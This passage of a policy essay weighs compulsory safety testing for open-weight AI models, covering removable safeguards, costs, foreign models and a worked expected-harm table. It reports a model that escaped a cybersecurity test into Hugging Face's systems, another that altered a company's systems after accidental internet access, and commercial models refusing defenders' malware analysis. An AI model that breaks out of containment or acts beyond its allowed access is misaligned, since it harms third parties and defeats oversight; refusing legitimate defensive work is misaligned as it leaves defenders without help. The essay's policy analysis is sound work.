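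MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or get around them by training another model on its answers (distillation). He argues that developers shouldn't leave safeguards out just because they can be removed. His comparison understates the difference between open and closed models, because a closed model's provider can notice and ban a customer who misuses hosted fine-tuning. The objection that safeguards can be removed holds against a test that measures only refusals, but is much weaker against one in which the developer removes the safeguards itself and measures what the model can then do.

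MacCarthy makes a better argument about ordinary use, which can cause harm even when nobody tampers with the safeguards. During a cybersecurity test, an outside contractor's mistake gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August, almost four weeks after releasing the model to customers. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that model less. An attack search might not have revealed the problem, since nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. A compulsory test should therefore also check how the unmodified model behaves when it has tools and the test environment is flawed.

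The software around a model also makes the prediction harder. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face as saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including the permissions an agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A tester can give the model good tools, but can't anticipate the tools people will build for it next year. The result is most informative about harm soon after release, when the tools people use are most like the tester's.

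A compulsory test may also give false comfort, because businesses could treat a pass as official approval and stop using their own filters. The risk is greater if the law takes effect before testers have reliable methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed US federal framework because its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist.

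Lawmakers could introduce the requirement in stages. They could first make developers run the test and publish its date, budget and results, then add a pass mark once independent testers using the same method reached similar results. Until then, a company could legally release a model that had performed very badly, but its customers, insurers and critics would know about the result. They lack this information about most open-weight models today. For a danger as serious as a biological weapon, a government might reasonably prefer an imperfect pass mark to none, as long as it described a pass as the absence of a known danger and not as proof of safety.

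### The cost to developers and defenders

A test with Tern's invented budget of $500,000 would add 0.25% to the cost of a leading model that took $200 million to develop. A $5 million test, with enough computing for the kind of adversary OpenAI imagined, would add only 2.5%. But if a small firm spends $100,000 adapting somebody else's model, the $500,000 test costs five times as much as the adaptation.

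Small developers would also need biologists, security staff and lawyers, whom large companies already employ. Secret rules make this disadvantage worse. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, criticizes the White House framework for this reason, since large companies have read it and the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

The usual remedy is to apply the duty only above a capability threshold, as the EU does. This would spare most small developers, but every developer near the threshold would still need a less expensive screening test to find out whether its model is above it. A small firm could also turn a harmless large model into a dangerous one. If the large model's developer has already tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make it, most firms that adapt the model shouldn't need to repeat the full test, but a firm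 that adds new dangerous knowledge or uses far more computing than the original test covered would need to.

Testing also produces altered models and working attacks, which Tern's developer had to protect from theft. If the test were compulsory, companies with poor security would produce them too, so the law should let those companies use secure computers run by a government or contractor. *Article 55* already requires developers to protect models with systemic risk against cyberattack, and requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential.

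*Claudini* argues that publishing attacks is justified because the weaknesses exist anyway, and silence only helps attackers who would have discovered them. This argument is strongest when the developer can repair the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, publishing an attack could tell more criminals about a flaw that will remain in many copies. A compulsory test avoids this problem if the developer fixes the flaw, or decides not to release the weights, before anyone publishes the attack.

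The harm to defenders is harder to estimate. Hall describes a case from summer 2026 in which an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model.

This case shows that defenders sometimes need a model whose refusals they can control. It doesn't show that the model should have gone untested, because a test blocks only the models that fail. But if the tester had counted every analysis of malicious code as a failure, the developer would have had an incentive to make its model useless for this work. A limit on the most dangerous abilities would harm defenders less than a limit on how often the model complies with requests about hacking.

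Even so, a strict limit on hacking ability could take a useful tool away from defenders. Special access to closed models would replace only part of what they lost. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer such access for defensive research, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A government that blocks a model because of its hacking ability should make sure defenders have a practical alternative.

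### Untested foreign models

A national test can't stop a foreign company from publishing an equally dangerous model. This is a practical problem for the United States because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese open-weight models. If an American test delayed American models, some users would probably switch to Chinese ones.

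Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. MacCarthy compares this argument to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and points out that many governments have banned guns anyway and made the public safer. The analogy is weaker than he suggests, because governments can seize guns, which take materials and work to replace, while anyone can copy a file as often as they like.

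His other answer is more persuasive. He would require every model on the US market to meet the same safety requirements, open or closed, American or foreign. The EU's rules already apply to foreign companies that put their models on its market. A US requirement would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, because an American business couldn't legally switch to an untested Chinese model. It would also give Chinese developers who wanted American customers a reason to run the test.

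A government can't use market access to control a developer that is willing to lose customers in that country, or a criminal who downloads the weights from abroad. A test required by one country therefore prevents the most misuse when that country's developers make the strongest open-weight models. At present, a test that covered only American models would miss many of the most capable open-weight models. MacCarthy's long-term solution is cooperation with China on a few narrow dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. He argues that the United States weakens its bargaining position by exempting open models from its own review.

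Hedlin draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He wants the United States to develop more open-weight models, so that both it and China have such models to regulate and neither can dismiss a proposed standard as an attempt to harm its industry. He also hopes American researchers will develop safeguards that are hard to remove and share them with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Both proposals depend on the two governments eventually accepting a common standard, and a well-tested national requirement could serve as that standard.

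### Competing positions on open weights

People who disagree about compulsory testing often disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous and how much harm it could do. Let d be the probability that a model is dangerous before the test, m the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and f the share of harmless models that it wrongly fails. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous is

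P(dangerous | pass) = d × m / (d × m + (1 − d) × (1 − f))

Publishing does more good than harm on average if this probability, multiplied by the harm a dangerous model would add, is smaller than the benefit of publishing. Suppose the test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones. The table shows harm as a multiple of the benefit, using invented figures for three kinds of model.

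| Chance that the model is dangerous | Harm if it is | Expected harm without a test | Expected harm after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 241 |

If a model has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the expected harm of releasing it untested is well below the benefit. Testing would mainly delay harmless models, because the test wrongly fails one in ten of them. This is the strongest argument against making the test a condition of release, and it applies to the great majority of open-weight models.

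Opponents of a compulsory test usually object to it even for very capable models. MacCarthy credits a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association with helping to get open models exempted from the federal review. The campaign opposed export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea. Stoica worries that a few companies would control the most powerful systems. Hosted access can't remove that concern, because the provider can always change the terms or withdraw access.

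Some alternatives encourage testing without making it a condition of release. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, with a total budget in the tens of billions of dollars. A developer whose model failed could still publish it but wouldn't get the money. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor for open weights, which means protection from liability, usually for people who meet certain conditions. These incentives could get careful companies to test more thoroughly, but a company that cared little about the payment or the protection could ignore them.

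In the table's second row, the test changes the decision. Without it, the expected harm is twice the benefit, and after a pass it is about half the benefit. This supports setting a threshold. Özcan and colleagues favour a tiered system, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the most dangerous fields, developers might eventually share some weights only with verified users, for approved purposes. OpenAI's request for capability-based rules follows a similar logic, although a large company can more easily afford such rules than its smaller competitors can.

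The table's last row supports the view that no test could justify publishing the most capable models. A pass reduces the expected harm by three quarters but still leaves it far greater than the benefit. To bring the harm below the benefit, the test could miss no more than about one dangerous model in 1,200. To be 95% confident that it was this reliable, by the same 3/n rule that applies to failed attacks, researchers would need to try it on about 3,700 models they knew to be dangerous and catch every one, and nobody has nearly that many.

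The conclusion depends on the assumed harm, which is a guess, and on the 10% starting probability. A developer could lower that probability by filtering dangerous material out of the training text, though the evidence that filtering withstands determined attackers is mixed. A release would also add much less harm if another company had already published a comparable model. A country that permanently withheld its most capable weights would therefore need other countries to do the same. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so its citizens could otherwise soon download a foreign model with the same abilities.
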